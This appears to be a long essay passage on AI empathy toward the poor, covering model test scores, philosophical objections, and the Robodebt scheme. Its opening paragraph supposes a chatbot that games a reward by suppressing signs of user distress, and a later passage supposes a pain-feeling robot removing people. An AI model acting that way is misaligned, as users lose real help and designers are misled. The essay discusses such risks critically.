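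A machine could also learn to avoid signs of suffering without relieving it. Heylighen describes reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward through a loophole without doing what its designers wanted. A chatbot that loses reward whenever a user seems distressed could help the tenant with her rent, but it could also stop asking how she is managing, or cheer her up until she stops mentioning it. People overwhelmed by another's pain tend to withdraw too, so a machine that works to improve people's circumstances might be safer than one that merely suffers when they do. Its response would be closer to compassion than to affective empathy.

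Such a machine would still need a measure of whether it had helped. If human raters supplied the measure, it could reflect their views about who deserves help. Counting prevented evictions would avoid this, because an eviction counts the same whatever caused it. But the system would then score best by choosing tenants whose homes it could save with the least money and effort, so it may pass over a woman who is likely to lose her next job as well.

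## Is it still empathy if nothing is felt?

Even if engineers built a machine that acted on the tenant's distress and saved her flat, many philosophers and psychologists would deny that it had empathised with her. The simplest argument for their view has two premises:

- Empathy requires sharing another person's feeling.
- Present AI systems feel nothing.

If both claims are true, current AI systems do not empathise. Both are open to question, but some leading sceptics don't rely on them. They think AI lacks something else, such as an intention to help or the ability to withhold empathy.

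### Does empathy require a shared feeling?

Affective empathy requires a shared feeling by definition, but cognitive empathy does not. A chatbot may work out that a tenant is afraid without being afraid itself, so a sceptic who says it lacks empathy and an enthusiast who says it has empathy can both be right. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) criticises researchers for disagreeing strongly about which definition is correct and sometimes dismissing empathic AI as "not real empathy" on that basis. It proposes asking instead which capabilities a system has.

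In health care, empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of research. A machine could meet this definition. Anyone who rejects a machine because it can't feel is holding it to a higher standard than doctors have to meet under this definition.

A sceptic can respond by weakening the requirement, so that empathy or compassion requires only some feeling of one's own about another person's suffering. A nurse who changes a burn dressing doesn't share her patient's pain, but she presumably feels something about it, such as concern. She would meet this weaker requirement, while a machine that feels nothing would not. This version is harder to rebut because it doesn't exclude calm, kind people.

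The Vatican made a fuller case of this kind in *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence published in January 2025. The note says that emotions reflect how a whole person, including the body, relates to the world, so they are more than facial expressions or well-chosen phrases. It adds that empathy involves recognising what is unique about someone and understanding even their silences, and concludes that AI can only simulate this. Researchers can test part of this case by checking whether a model understands why the tenant left a letter unanswered, and a good model might do better than a tired official. But the model's answers could not settle whether empathy requires a whole person.

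### High scores for understanding, low scores for feeling

Between June and November 2024, Williams and Rosman gave eleven language models psychological tests designed for people (*Heartificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three of the tests measured cognitive empathy, and a questionnaire measured affective empathy. The human scores used for comparison came from earlier studies.

A study reports that large models "consistently outperformed humans" on cognitive empathy, but its results are more mixed. In one test, the models had to explain stories about misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got perfect scores, but the people they outscored were children aged 12 or younger.

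Another test involves choosing the emotion a situation would produce. GPT-4o was right 80 per cent of the time, while 118 psychology students in Sydney averaged 71 per cent. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, GPT-4o did better than about four in five of them. Claude (73 per cent) and Gemini (71 per cent) scored about the same as the students.

In the last of these tests, the models had to recognise emotions from pictures of people's eyes. GPT-4o averaged 83 per cent and 200 master's students in Milan averaged 67, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude averaged only 40. The students were better than all three models at recognising fear, which is what the tenant feels, though a chatbot would normally have to recognise it from her words. Newer models may well do better on all these tests.

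But undergraduates scored higher than the AI models on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks respondents how often statements about their feelings apply to them. They scored about 44 out of 64, while GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 12.5 and Gemini 12. Five of the other models scored 0.

Those zeros are odd. The questionnaire has 16 statements worth up to four points each, and the standard scoring reverses the points for the half that describe indifference. A machine that answered "never" to everything, as one might expect of something without feelings, would get 32 points, more than twice GPT-4o's score. To get 0, it would have to answer "never" to every statement about concern and "always" to every statement about indifference. Williams and Rosman describe their scores as the sum of the responses and don't mention reversing any. If they didn't, a zero just means that a model answered "never"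 throughout, and the comparison with the students isn't valid.

The main problem is that the score reflects how a language model was trained to describe itself, and better scoring would not solve that. The model's training data probably included this questionnaire, its scoring key, many descriptions of human feelings and many statements that AI has none. Post-training then shapes its self-descriptions further. A developer could presumably train the same model to score 60 or 0, so neither a low score nor a high one shows whether it feels anything. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-reports are a doubtful measure even in people, but they still take the low scores as a sign that models lack genuine emotional experience.

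The models' training data may also have included the cognitive tests, which could inflate their scores. Researchers can address that by writing new stories, but new statements wouldn't fix the questionnaire, because the model would still be reporting on itself.

Williams and Rosman suggest that strong cognitive empathy combined with weak affective empathy lets models support people without fatigue or bias. But their tests didn't vary whose feelings the models had to judge, so the tests provide no evidence about bias.

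### Do present systems really feel nothing?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is sure that AI systems feel nothing. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, he explains that language models sound as if they had an inner life because they learn to predict text written by people, who often use first-person phrases like "I decided". This is a good reason not to believe a chatbot that says its heart is breaking for a tenant. But it doesn't prove the chatbot feels nothing, because a model trained on such text would probably produce the same words whether or not it felt anything.

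Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, and call it "linguistic pareidolia". They add that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may still be accurate, but that each capacity needs its own evidence. Good evidence that a model can plan, for instance, is not evidence that it can suffer.

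Theories of consciousness disagree about what would count as evidence of feeling. According to global workspace theory, a person is conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once, and a computer could in principle work in a similar way. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so running the right program on an ordinary computer would not be enough. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) summarises the views of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who ties feelings to a body that can flourish or be in distress. His account would seem to rule out feelings in a chatbot, but perhaps not in every robot.

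Some people who build these systems don't rule out consciousness. Closer to Truth's *If a computer could speak we could not understand it* describes a film in which an Anthropic employee says it is prudent to take the possibility seriously, given "our massive uncertainty". The article calls the film partly marketing, and a company may benefit if its product seems mysterious.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that present systems feel nothing, though nobody has proved it. Even if they do feel something, the sceptics could still be right that they lack empathy. Singer's definition of affective empathy requires a feeling that resembles the other person's and arises from it. A model could have some kind of experience while processing the tenant's message without feeling anything like her fear, or any concern about it.

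### Can a machine help only by accident?

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that empathic AI in medicine is "impossible, immoral, or both", however good the engineering becomes. It starts from research showing that patients reveal more of their history to a doctor who seems emotionally attuned to them. They are also more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and trust depends heavily on whether she seems genuinely worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients cope better if they sense empathy when they discuss their diagnosis. Something similar may be true outside medicine, since a tenant might mention her drinking only to a caseworker who seemed to care.

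Montemayor and colleagues say that a person needs no particular conscious feeling to give empathy, but she must be an emotional being who attends closely to the patient, follows each change in the patient's mood, and is guided by an intention to help. In their view, a machine can't provide the benefits of empathy because it can only apply rules and inferences to a description of a case. Without an intention to help, it has nothing to direct its attention to what matters, so it can pick out the right thing only by luck.

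This objection is strongest for situations that nobody planned for, such as a form with no box for the most important fact. But "luck" is too strong a word. A smoke alarm doesn't intend to save anyone, yet it isn't luck that it goes off when there is smoke. Training could likewise make a model reliable at spotting a deadline that a frightened tenant has overlooked. We would need experiments to find out whether it would stay reliable in cases unlike those it was trained on, because general reasoning about machines can't settle that.

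It is also unclear why no machine could have a motive to help. The simulated agents that fed a hungry partner because its hunger affected their own state had a simple, self-interested motive. Montemayor and colleagues say that even hypothetical conscious machines would lack the necessary motivation because it is "an essentially social and emotional phenomenon", but they don't show that such machines couldn't be social and emotional.

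Montemayor and colleagues' medical evidence doesn't show that a machine couldn't provide the benefits of empathy either. All three benefits depend on how patients perceive the doctor, so a machine might produce them too if patients perceived it as attentive. They would call that manipulation, but this is a moral objection to using such a machine and doesn't show that it wouldn't work.

### Empathy that someone could have withheld

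The psychologist Anat Perry thinks a machine's empathy is worth less because the machine gives up nothing to offer it. She argues this in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) and in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024), written with Rubin, Arnon and others. People have limited time and emotional strength, so they often avoid empathy and tend to save it for those close to them. Giving it anyway shows the recipient that she matters. A chatbot's response is "essentially cost-free", and it would respond with similar enthusiasm to anyone. If a caseworker stays late to help the tenant, she learns that he gave up part of his evening for her, which she can't learn from a chatbot's response.

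People's preference for replies labelled as human suggests that they value empathy that is actually felt. Perry's team found this preference across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025). A summary by Harvard D3 adds that whether people believed a human or an AI wrote a reply made almost no difference when the reply mainly expressed understanding, but it mattered when the reply expressed shared feeling or care. Many participants were also willing to wait a long time for a human reply.

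Perry (2026) suggests in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* that people value empathy partly because it predicts how someone will treat them. A caseworker who made an effort for a tenant today may well answer their call next month. A chatbot may also be available next month, but not because it expressed sympathy today.

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) reply in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* that the worth of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient believes about it. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. They also doubt that empathy has to be scarce. In one study they cite, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. The person hugged would hardly value the hug less because the other person believed empathy was unlimited.

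In Perry's theory, empathy is valuable because people give it selectively. This explains why a poor person might treasure a caseworker's empathy, but also why she might not get any. A caseworker who stays late for a tenant who was laid off, but not for one who drank, shows the second tenant how little she matters. A system that responded equally to everyone would be better for deciding who gets help, though Lukk's results give reason to doubt that current models respond equally. Tagesson and Stenseke imagine meeting Perry's standard with personalised systems that treat one user as more important than anyone else. This might suit a companion, but it would be a serious fault in a system that assesses applications to a hardship fund.

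Equal treatment by a machine would still not give the tenant recognition from other people. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that chatbots can't offer patients mutual recognition, which it considers more basic than empathy. They may be unable to offer it to poor people either. The poor man Smith describes suffers because other people take no notice of him, and they would go on ignoring him even if a chatbot replied to him attentively.

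Several of these sceptics, including Perry, Montemayor and Fairweather, co-wrote a short letter, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). Its title presupposes that AI has no empathy. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, cite the letter and Perry's 2023 article when they call AI empathy "fake" because present systems "neither understand nor share our feelings". If "understand" means cognitive empathy, GPT-4o's score on the test of situations and emotions counts against the claim that these systems don't understand our feelings.

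*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) asks what people gain from models rather than debating whether models can be empathic. It says that expressions of empathy, whatever produces them, can leave people feeling validated and understood. Bloom, a coauthor, has long argued against relying on shared feeling.

Their reply is convincing for some of what the tenant needs. Whether the chatbot feels anything may not matter if she wants to calm down enough to fill in a form, or to know which papers to attach. It matters more if she wants to know that somebody would care if she lost her home, because comfort from a chatbot could make her feel that somebody does without making it true.

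### Never hungry, never evicted

The tenant might object that a machine can't understand her because it has never been hungry or evicted. Stewart (2024) makes a general version of this argument in *The human biological advantage over AI*. He thinks only a being with a central nervous system can grasp what suffering means, and he quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who holds that one must have felt pain to understand what it is to inflict it. He writes that people work to reduce child poverty because they know what suffering feels like, whereas an AI system might act kindly, but only until its calculations favoured something else.

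If the argument is that only people who have been poor can understand poverty, it excludes machines, but also the many officials and donors who have never been poor. That seems too strict, because an official who has listened to claimants for twenty years may understand a good deal. Having been poor doesn't guarantee sympathy either. In the SilverSpoon dilemmas, annotators from the lower end of the social scale condemned people more often than those from the upper end.

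A more plausible version requires only some experience of pain, fear or loss. The official meets this requirement, since he has been frightened at some point even if he has never been evicted, but a machine that has never felt anything does not. How much this difference matters depends on what the official gains from his experience.

An official who imagines himself in a tenant's place learns less about her situation than he may think. According to Montemayor and colleagues, empathy means imagining how it feels to be in a situation shaped by the details of another person's life, rather than how we would feel in her place. The official has to learn those details from the tenant or from people like her. A model can learn some of them from written accounts, but poor people probably wrote too few of the accounts it was trained on.

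Experience helps him more in seeing how much her fear matters. He knows that fear is bad because it was bad for him, while a model may know only that people describe it that way. Yet this knowledge often fails to move people. The pedestrians who gave less to a shabbily dressed man, and the students who avoided a homeless man's more moving appeal, could all feel and had presumably suffered at some time. Feeling does not reliably prevent indifference, though Stewart may be right that it is what makes people care about poverty.

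Perhaps a machine with a body could come closer to felt empathy than a chatbot. Lim and Yalçin compare a robot's low battery to hunger and its overheated motors to being too hot. But they point out that people don't readily conclude that a robot vacuum cleaner feels bad when it returns to its charger with a low battery. They suggest that a more convincing robot would need a central system that evaluates its bodily states as good or bad, and a long period of learning among people, much like a childhood. Lim and a colleague have built a basic version, but whether any such robot would feel something is unsettled, as are the theories of consciousness.

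Suppose one robot did go hungry. Unlike people, robots can build on one another's learning, so thousands of others might carry traces of that hunger. But a robot that runs low on power near a charger is much like an official who has skipped lunch. Poverty also means not knowing whether there will be enough next week, and having to ask for help from people who may refuse and think less of you for asking. To give a robot that experience, engineers would have to make its power supply depend on people who sometimes refused it.

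Lim and Yalçin call it "morally fraught" to create robots that can feel pain. They also warn that such a robot might try to remove the sources of its pain, which could include the people who came to it for empathy. If engineers took these risks and succeeded, the robot would be in about the same position as a comfortable official is now. It could draw on its own hunger to take the tenant's seriously, but she would still have to explain the rest of her situation.

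## Should AI systems display empathy toward the poor?

A chatbot that feels nothing can still tell a tenant that it understands how frightened she must be. Whether it should is a moral question, and the answer may differ between a charity's helpline and a government office that is about to demand money from her.

### Sympathy that doesn't run out

Inzlicht, Cameron, D'Cruz and Bloom had disagreed about empathy before they wrote *In praise of empathic AI* together. In their informal tests, based on classic experiments, ChatGPT showed no bias between groups, did not avoid sympathising with strangers, and did not become less sympathetic with repetition. It also refused to move the person it was sympathising with ahead of others, citing fairness.

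All of this would be welcome in a benefits office, where a caseworker who has already heard eleven people describe their hardships that day may have little sympathy left for the tenant. But a model can treat racial groups alike and still respond less favorably to a person because she drinks, as Lukk's models did.

Inzlicht and colleagues also cite research in which people told a virtual agent more about themselves than they told a person, because they worried less about being judged. The tenant might mention her drinking to a chatbot before anyone else. That could get her help sooner, but it could cost her money if the organisation that runs the chatbot also scores her application to the hardship fund.

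For poor people, the price is a large part of the attraction, though the four don't discuss what care costs. A counsellor may charge more for an hour than the tenant has left for the week, while many chatbots are free and answer at three in the morning. Marketing professor Stefano Puntoni and his colleagues found that chatbots programmed to respond with empathy made people feel less lonely, at least briefly, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend*. That relief is worth having for someone with nobody to talk to, even if it is short.

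### Why the author of *Against Empathy* can praise empathic AI

Bloom could sign this article without contradicting *Against Empathy*, where he objects to using shared feeling to decide whom to help. He compares it to a spotlight because it picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark, and people tend to point it at those who are close or similar to them. He has never objected to kindness, or denied that people in trouble like to feel understood.

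The article on AI discusses comforting people but not how to choose which of them to help. A chatbot would come close to what Bloom recommends if it spoke kindly to every applicant while need and published rules determined who got the money.

His two positions are consistent only if the kind words are addressed to the applicant. Suppose the charity's committee asks a model to summarise each file, and the model writes a moving account of one tenant's fear and a dull account of another's. Even if the model is impartial, its summaries may make the committee members want to move the first tenant up the list, as people in Batson's experiment did with the dying girl.

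### Pretend empathy

Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports the charge that chatbots' "pretend empathy" loosens people's grasp of reality. The evidence includes interviews with parents whose children believe a person is inside the phone. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who published the book *Artificial Intimacy* in 2026, says that adults who form a connection with a robot also start to think it is alive and cares about them.

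Inzlicht and colleagues agree that it would be dishonest and manipulative to hide that the sympathy comes from a machine. They think people can benefit from it even when they know its source, much as viewers grow attached to a character in a television series. This doesn't answer Turkle's worry, because she describes people who could say, if asked, that they are talking to software, but who gradually stop believing it. Interviews about children are weak evidence that this would happen to a woman who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, though it is more likely if she writes to it every night.

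Developers can avoid much of the deception by choosing wording that doesn't attribute feelings to the model. For example, "Most people would be frightened by a letter like this, and there is still time to act" may comfort the person who received the letter as much as "My heart is breaking for you," which describes a feeling the model probably doesn't have.

A more serious deception concerns the organisation behind the chatbot. If a benefits office's chatbot writes "we care about your situation", the tenant may reasonably take this as information about how the office will treat her. The people in the office have intentions, so the sentence can be a lie whether or not the chatbot itself can have any.

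### When sympathy insults

Even sincere sympathy can be unwelcome. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás opens *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022) with a passage from Bernardine Evaristo's novel *Girl, Woman, Other* in which a character says, "I feel sorry for you, not in a patronizing way, it's empathy, actually". The speaker clearly expects someone to find the remark patronizing.

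The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a related point about welfare policy in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She imagined a state that compensates people for their bad luck and encloses a letter explaining that they are too untalented or too unattractive for anyone to want them. The recipients might need the money, but the letter would insult them. A language model could give thousands of people a similar message in much gentler words. If the tenant asks which form to use and the reply begins by saying how hard her life must be, it includes a judgment of her life that she didn't ask for.

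The risk is greatest when signs of poverty trigger the sympathy. A developer could test for this by asking whether the reply would seem strange if it were sent to a management consultant with the same debt. If it would, the model is probably responding to the tenant's job rather than her message.

None of this is a reason to be cold. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian inquiry into a scheme that wrongly accused benefit recipients of owing money, recommended that the benefits agency use plain language, be sensitive to financial stress, and avoid language and conduct that reinforce stigma and shame. An AI system's reply can do all of this without expressing pity.

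### Kind words instead of money

A government that can't or won't raise benefits could buy a sympathetic chatbot for much less. The chatbot would tell a tenant who can't pay her rent that her worries are understandable, but she still wouldn't have the money. She might also complain less because she felt that somebody had listened.

A chatbot can offer a poor person both kind words and help claiming a payment. Kind words alone would be a poor substitute for welfare payments or compensation, worse than substituting one of those for the other, which is already disputed. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that the head of the Robodebt inquiry wanted higher welfare payments instead of a compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex to set up. One welfare group answered that higher payments were no substitute for compensation.

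Sympathy also can't replace a right, because a right doesn't depend on anyone's sympathy. The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State* (2024) cites *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court case that guarantees some benefit recipients an oral hearing before the government ends their payments. These recipients have a right to that hearing even if nobody likes them.

### Machines for the poor, people for the rich

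One objection to the cost argument is that if machines cost less than human attention, poor people may get the machines while rich people keep their human doctors, advisers and carers.

Whether this is bad for the tenant depends on what help she would otherwise have had. A chatbot is better than having no one to talk to, but not necessarily better than the adviser whom the charity dismissed after buying it. Ranchordás reports that an automated system called MiDAS, which decided unemployment claims and looked for fraud, let Michigan's unemployment agency cut more than 400 workers. The agency then left over 90 per cent of calls to its helpline unanswered.

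Some defenders of automation accept that this must not happen. Penn Today's *The right to human empathy in an automated state* summarises law professor Cary Coglianese's view that people facing life-altering decisions deserve to have real humans listen to them. He thinks well-planned automation could make dealings with government more humane. That is possible if machines take over the routine work and officials spend the time they save with people like the tenant, but it won't happen if the agency bought the machines mainly to employ fewer officials.

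Poor people can also face disproportionate suspicion from automated systems. Ranchordás quotes Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, who warned of a future in which governments use data-matching to punish the slightest irregularity by benefit recipients while carefully sparing the well-off.

### Does empathic AI make people care less about one another?

Even if a chatbot's sympathy is good for the tenant, it might change how other people treat her. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy from machines will find human sympathy disappointing. They also worry that people will leave expressing concern to machines and become worse at it, as drivers who rely on GPS may become worse at finding their own way. For example, a caseworker who let a model write the consoling paragraph in each letter might stop thinking about what it should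 say.

*Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria that tested a related worry. The researchers asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Some read about a highly empathic chatbot, and others about one that gave more generic replies. Students who imagined the empathic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people. In a second experiment with 350 students, both effects were larger when the students imagined the chatbot sitting beside them through augmented reality.

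The title of Petrova's article goes far beyond this. The students predicted how they would feel after a conversation that never took place, and nobody counted how often they saw their friends. The researchers also read online posts by users of chatbots such as Replika, some of whom admitted to neglecting real friends. These posts are evidence that such neglect happens, but they can't show how common it is.

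Shi, Yin and Teng found a more hopeful effect in the six experiments of *Empathetic AI Encounters* (2025). People who had dealt with a more empathic AI were more inclined to donate, gave more and were more willing to volunteer than those with a less empathic one. One experiment used a live conversation with an AI, and another used real incentives.

These findings are compatible, since a person can see less of her friends and give more to strangers. But both teams compared a warm machine with a cooler one, so neither study shows what happens when a machine replaces a person. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore made that comparison with shops, and found that AI-run shops made customers less willing to volunteer or donate than shops with human staff did (NTU, 2026). The difference disappeared when people imagined shopping with family or friends, or when the business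 presented the AI as a way to make customers' lives easier.

A charity may therefore make people slightly more generous by replacing a curt online form with a warm chatbot, but less generous by replacing its receptionist with one. This is a guess based on experiments in other settings, and it needs testing.

Shi and colleagues think their effect arises because an empathic AI seems more human, so people follow its example as they would a person's. Giving the AI a human name and icon made the effect stronger. If this explanation is right, the extra generosity depends on the impression that Turkle objects to, and a developer who took care to remind users that they were talking to software might lose some of the donations.

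*Spillover of Empathy*, a registered trial, is designed to test whether receiving AI empathy makes people more helpful when helping takes effort. Under the registered design, participants state the longest time, up to 15 minutes, that they would spend on a writing task. The computer may then draw a random time. If that time is within their limit, they must write for that long; otherwise, they do no writing. Because the draw sets the length, participants gain nothing by overstating or understating their limit. They can also donate part of a bonus to a nonprofit. Even a clear result would not show whether people became kinder to the poor, because someone can donate to an animal shelter and still resent people on benefits.

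### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It used tax records and simple arithmetic, not a language model. The scheme is a useful test of what empathy could add because its harm is well documented and its method is easy to understand.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. But the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, sometimes a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income.

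Take an invented student whose case resembles that of Deanna Amato, who brought a successful court challenge. She earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, which is 13 fortnights and the first half of the Australian tax year. In January she stops work to study. She claims a student benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400 a fortnight. The calculation then runs as follows:

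- Average income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 0.5 × ($1,000 − $400) = $300 a fortnight
- Supposed debt: 13 × $300 = $3,900

A 10 per cent penalty, which the scheme could add, brings the demand to $4,290. She owes nothing.

Income averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and very few benefit recipients do. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes a report to the royal commission. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* attributes the report to Professor Whiteford, who found that, among recipients with any earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over a tax year.

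### What the inquiries found

*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Tasmanian Times's reprint of the commission's overview, calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Before the scheme, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient, and asked employers for details if that didn't explain the discrepancy. Robodebt aimed to deal with 866,857 discrepancies, mostly without involving an official, and left recipients to prove the figures wrong.

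Many couldn't. The demands went back as far as five years, although the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Letters went to old addresses. Some people logged on and confirmed their total earnings for the year, as the letter instructed, and nobody warned them that the system would average the total and charge them. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had received debts based on averaging.

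The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by Prime Minister Albanese and several of his ministers, put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

Officials had known of the legal problem from the start. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the Cabinet proposal did not mention it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred, and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared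 the other four people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because too little of the evidence would be admissible in court.

### Would empathy have prevented it?

A more sympathetic letter would not have helped the student, who would still have had a demand for $4,290. A sympathetic chatbot could have made matters worse if the department had trained it to help people finish the online form, because it would have patiently guided them to confirm their yearly earnings and more of them would have ended up with false debts.

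The officials did have some cognitive empathy, much like the understanding Bloom's con man has of his victims. According to the Tasmanian Times reprint, staff drew on "behavioural insights" when they decided to leave the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. They had worked out what people would do without a number to call, and used this to push them online.

Concern for recipients might have prevented the harm if it had come early enough. A designer who wanted to know how the scheme would affect casual workers could have asked one, or asked a welfare organisation, but the department consulted no such outside group. By January 2017, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. Ministers responded by insisting that they were recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. They already had enough information about the suffering, but they had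 promised large savings, which gave them a reason to disregard it.

The law would have been enough if officials had followed it. It already based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so a lawful system would not have raised debts from averaged income alone. But the officials responsible for following the law hid the problem from the people who could have enforced it.

People with discretion did help in individual cases. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled some of the debts because average income can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging income in all the others, so only people with the confidence to appeal benefited.

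A human check at the end of an automated process is also less reliable than it sounds. Ranchordás reports that MiDAS wrongly found fraud in 93 per cent of cases that involved no person. When a person was involved, the error rate was still 44 per cent, because staff often trusted the system.

A duty to obtain evidence of actual earnings before demanding repayment, enforceable by an independent body, would probably have protected more people than any amount of empathy in the letters. But people have to write and enforce such rules. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, thought lasting change would require politicians to stop setting taxpayers against welfare recipients, since the evidence before her was that welfare fraud was tiny.

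### Empathy as a duty to find out

Ranchordás offers a version of empathy that fits into law and doesn't require anyone to feel anything. She defines "administrative empathy" as a duty of public authorities to gather different perspectives on citizens' needs and keep their dealings with citizens meaningful.

The duty applies at two points. Before an authority automates a service, it should ask who will struggle with it, design the forms for them and keep an alternative for people who can't use computers. Someone would then have asked the student how her earnings were spread over the year. After a decision has gone wrong, the authority should look for facts the system missed and, within limits, forgive honest mistakes. The tenant who left a letter unopened could then get another chance to answer it.

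One of her main examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly labelled about 26,000 families as fraudsters. Some families had only forgotten a signature or failed to report a small change in income. The statute itself appeared to require parents to repay the whole benefit if they had not been entitled to it, and officials and courts applied it even more harshly than it was written. Ranchordás (2024) later cited Robodebt alongside this case, but more lawful administration would have stopped Robodebt, while it would not have been enough in the Netherlands because the law left officials little room for mercy.

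Critics object that empathy makes law unpredictable and invites favouritism. Ranchordás answers that officials already have discretion, and that institutions can set its limits. But one study she relies on gives the critics some support, since it found that the empathy officials showed very often depended on the attitude of the people who approached them. A tenant who arrives angry because this is her fourth office may therefore get less understanding. Requiring officials to find out the facts would protect her better than encouraging them to sympathise, because they would have to ask about the other three offices whether or not they liked her.

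Ranchordás considers it risky to make automated systems imitate empathy, because they could manipulate people. She also thinks poverty needs a human approach with as little automation as possible. This second view seems too sweeping, because in one of her own examples automation helps people without expressing sympathy. In Estonia, the government offers parents of a newborn the benefits they are entitled to, so exhausted parents only have to confirm instead of filling out an application.

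Automatic payments and automatic demands for repayment carry different risks. If a computer wrongly pays somebody $50, the public loses $50, but if it wrongly demands $4,290 from someone who lives from week to week, she may lose her home. An authority could reasonably let machines offer money automatically but require a person to examine the evidence before demanding any back. People missing from the records would still need an office they could walk into, because automatic offers wouldn't reach them. Ranchordás also warns that Estonia is small and its system is hard to copy.

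### Should a model copy our judgements or correct them?

Models already tend to copy the public's judgements about who deserves help. When an office uses a model to rank applications, the model's developers can leave this tendency as it is or try to change it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel pointed out that people's preferences can be ill-informed or unjust, so a system that follows them faithfully may still treat people badly. He proposed looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He didn't think developers should simply build in the moral theory they believe to be true, because people reasonably disagree about morality.

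If a model copied the public's judgement, the tenant who drank would get less money than the tenant whose employer laid her off. One argument for copying it is that a fund spends other people's money, and the donors or taxpayers may care how an applicant got into trouble. But people judge differently at a glance in the street than when they have time to think, so the model's treatment of the tenant who drank would depend on which kind of judgement it had learned.

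Correcting is no simpler, because it could mean several things. If only need counts, the two tenants rank equally. If the most vulnerable come first, her drinking might move her up. If the aim is to prevent as many evictions as possible, she could still rank below the other tenant, because she may lose her next job too. That would be hard on her, but it wouldn't be a punishment, and treatment for her drinking would rightly improve her position, because she would be more likely to keep a job.

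Gabriel considered several ways to find fair principles, including looking for values that are already widely shared, such as human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to an adequate standard of living, including housing, which favours treating the tenants alike. But the same article promises security to anyone who loses their livelihood "in circumstances beyond his control", so it also distinguishes between blameless and blameworthy need.

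Behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing who they will be. People who could turn out to be the tenant who drank would have little reason to want her punished. They might still accept a rule that considered her prospects, since they could also turn out to be the next applicant in the queue.

A third option is to combine people's views through something like a vote. This would give the decision a democratic basis, but a majority can be contemptuous of a minority. Giving poor people more of a say would be fairer, but it might not help this tenant, since the poorer annotators in SilverSpoon judged more strictly.

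None of these methods gives a developer in another country the authority to settle the matter. For public benefits, that authority belongs to the legislature, subject to the courts. A charity's trustees may decide, within the law, how to spend its own fund, and they have to decide whether drinking should count. If they only ask a model to put the "most deserving" first, they in effect adopt whatever standard its training produced.

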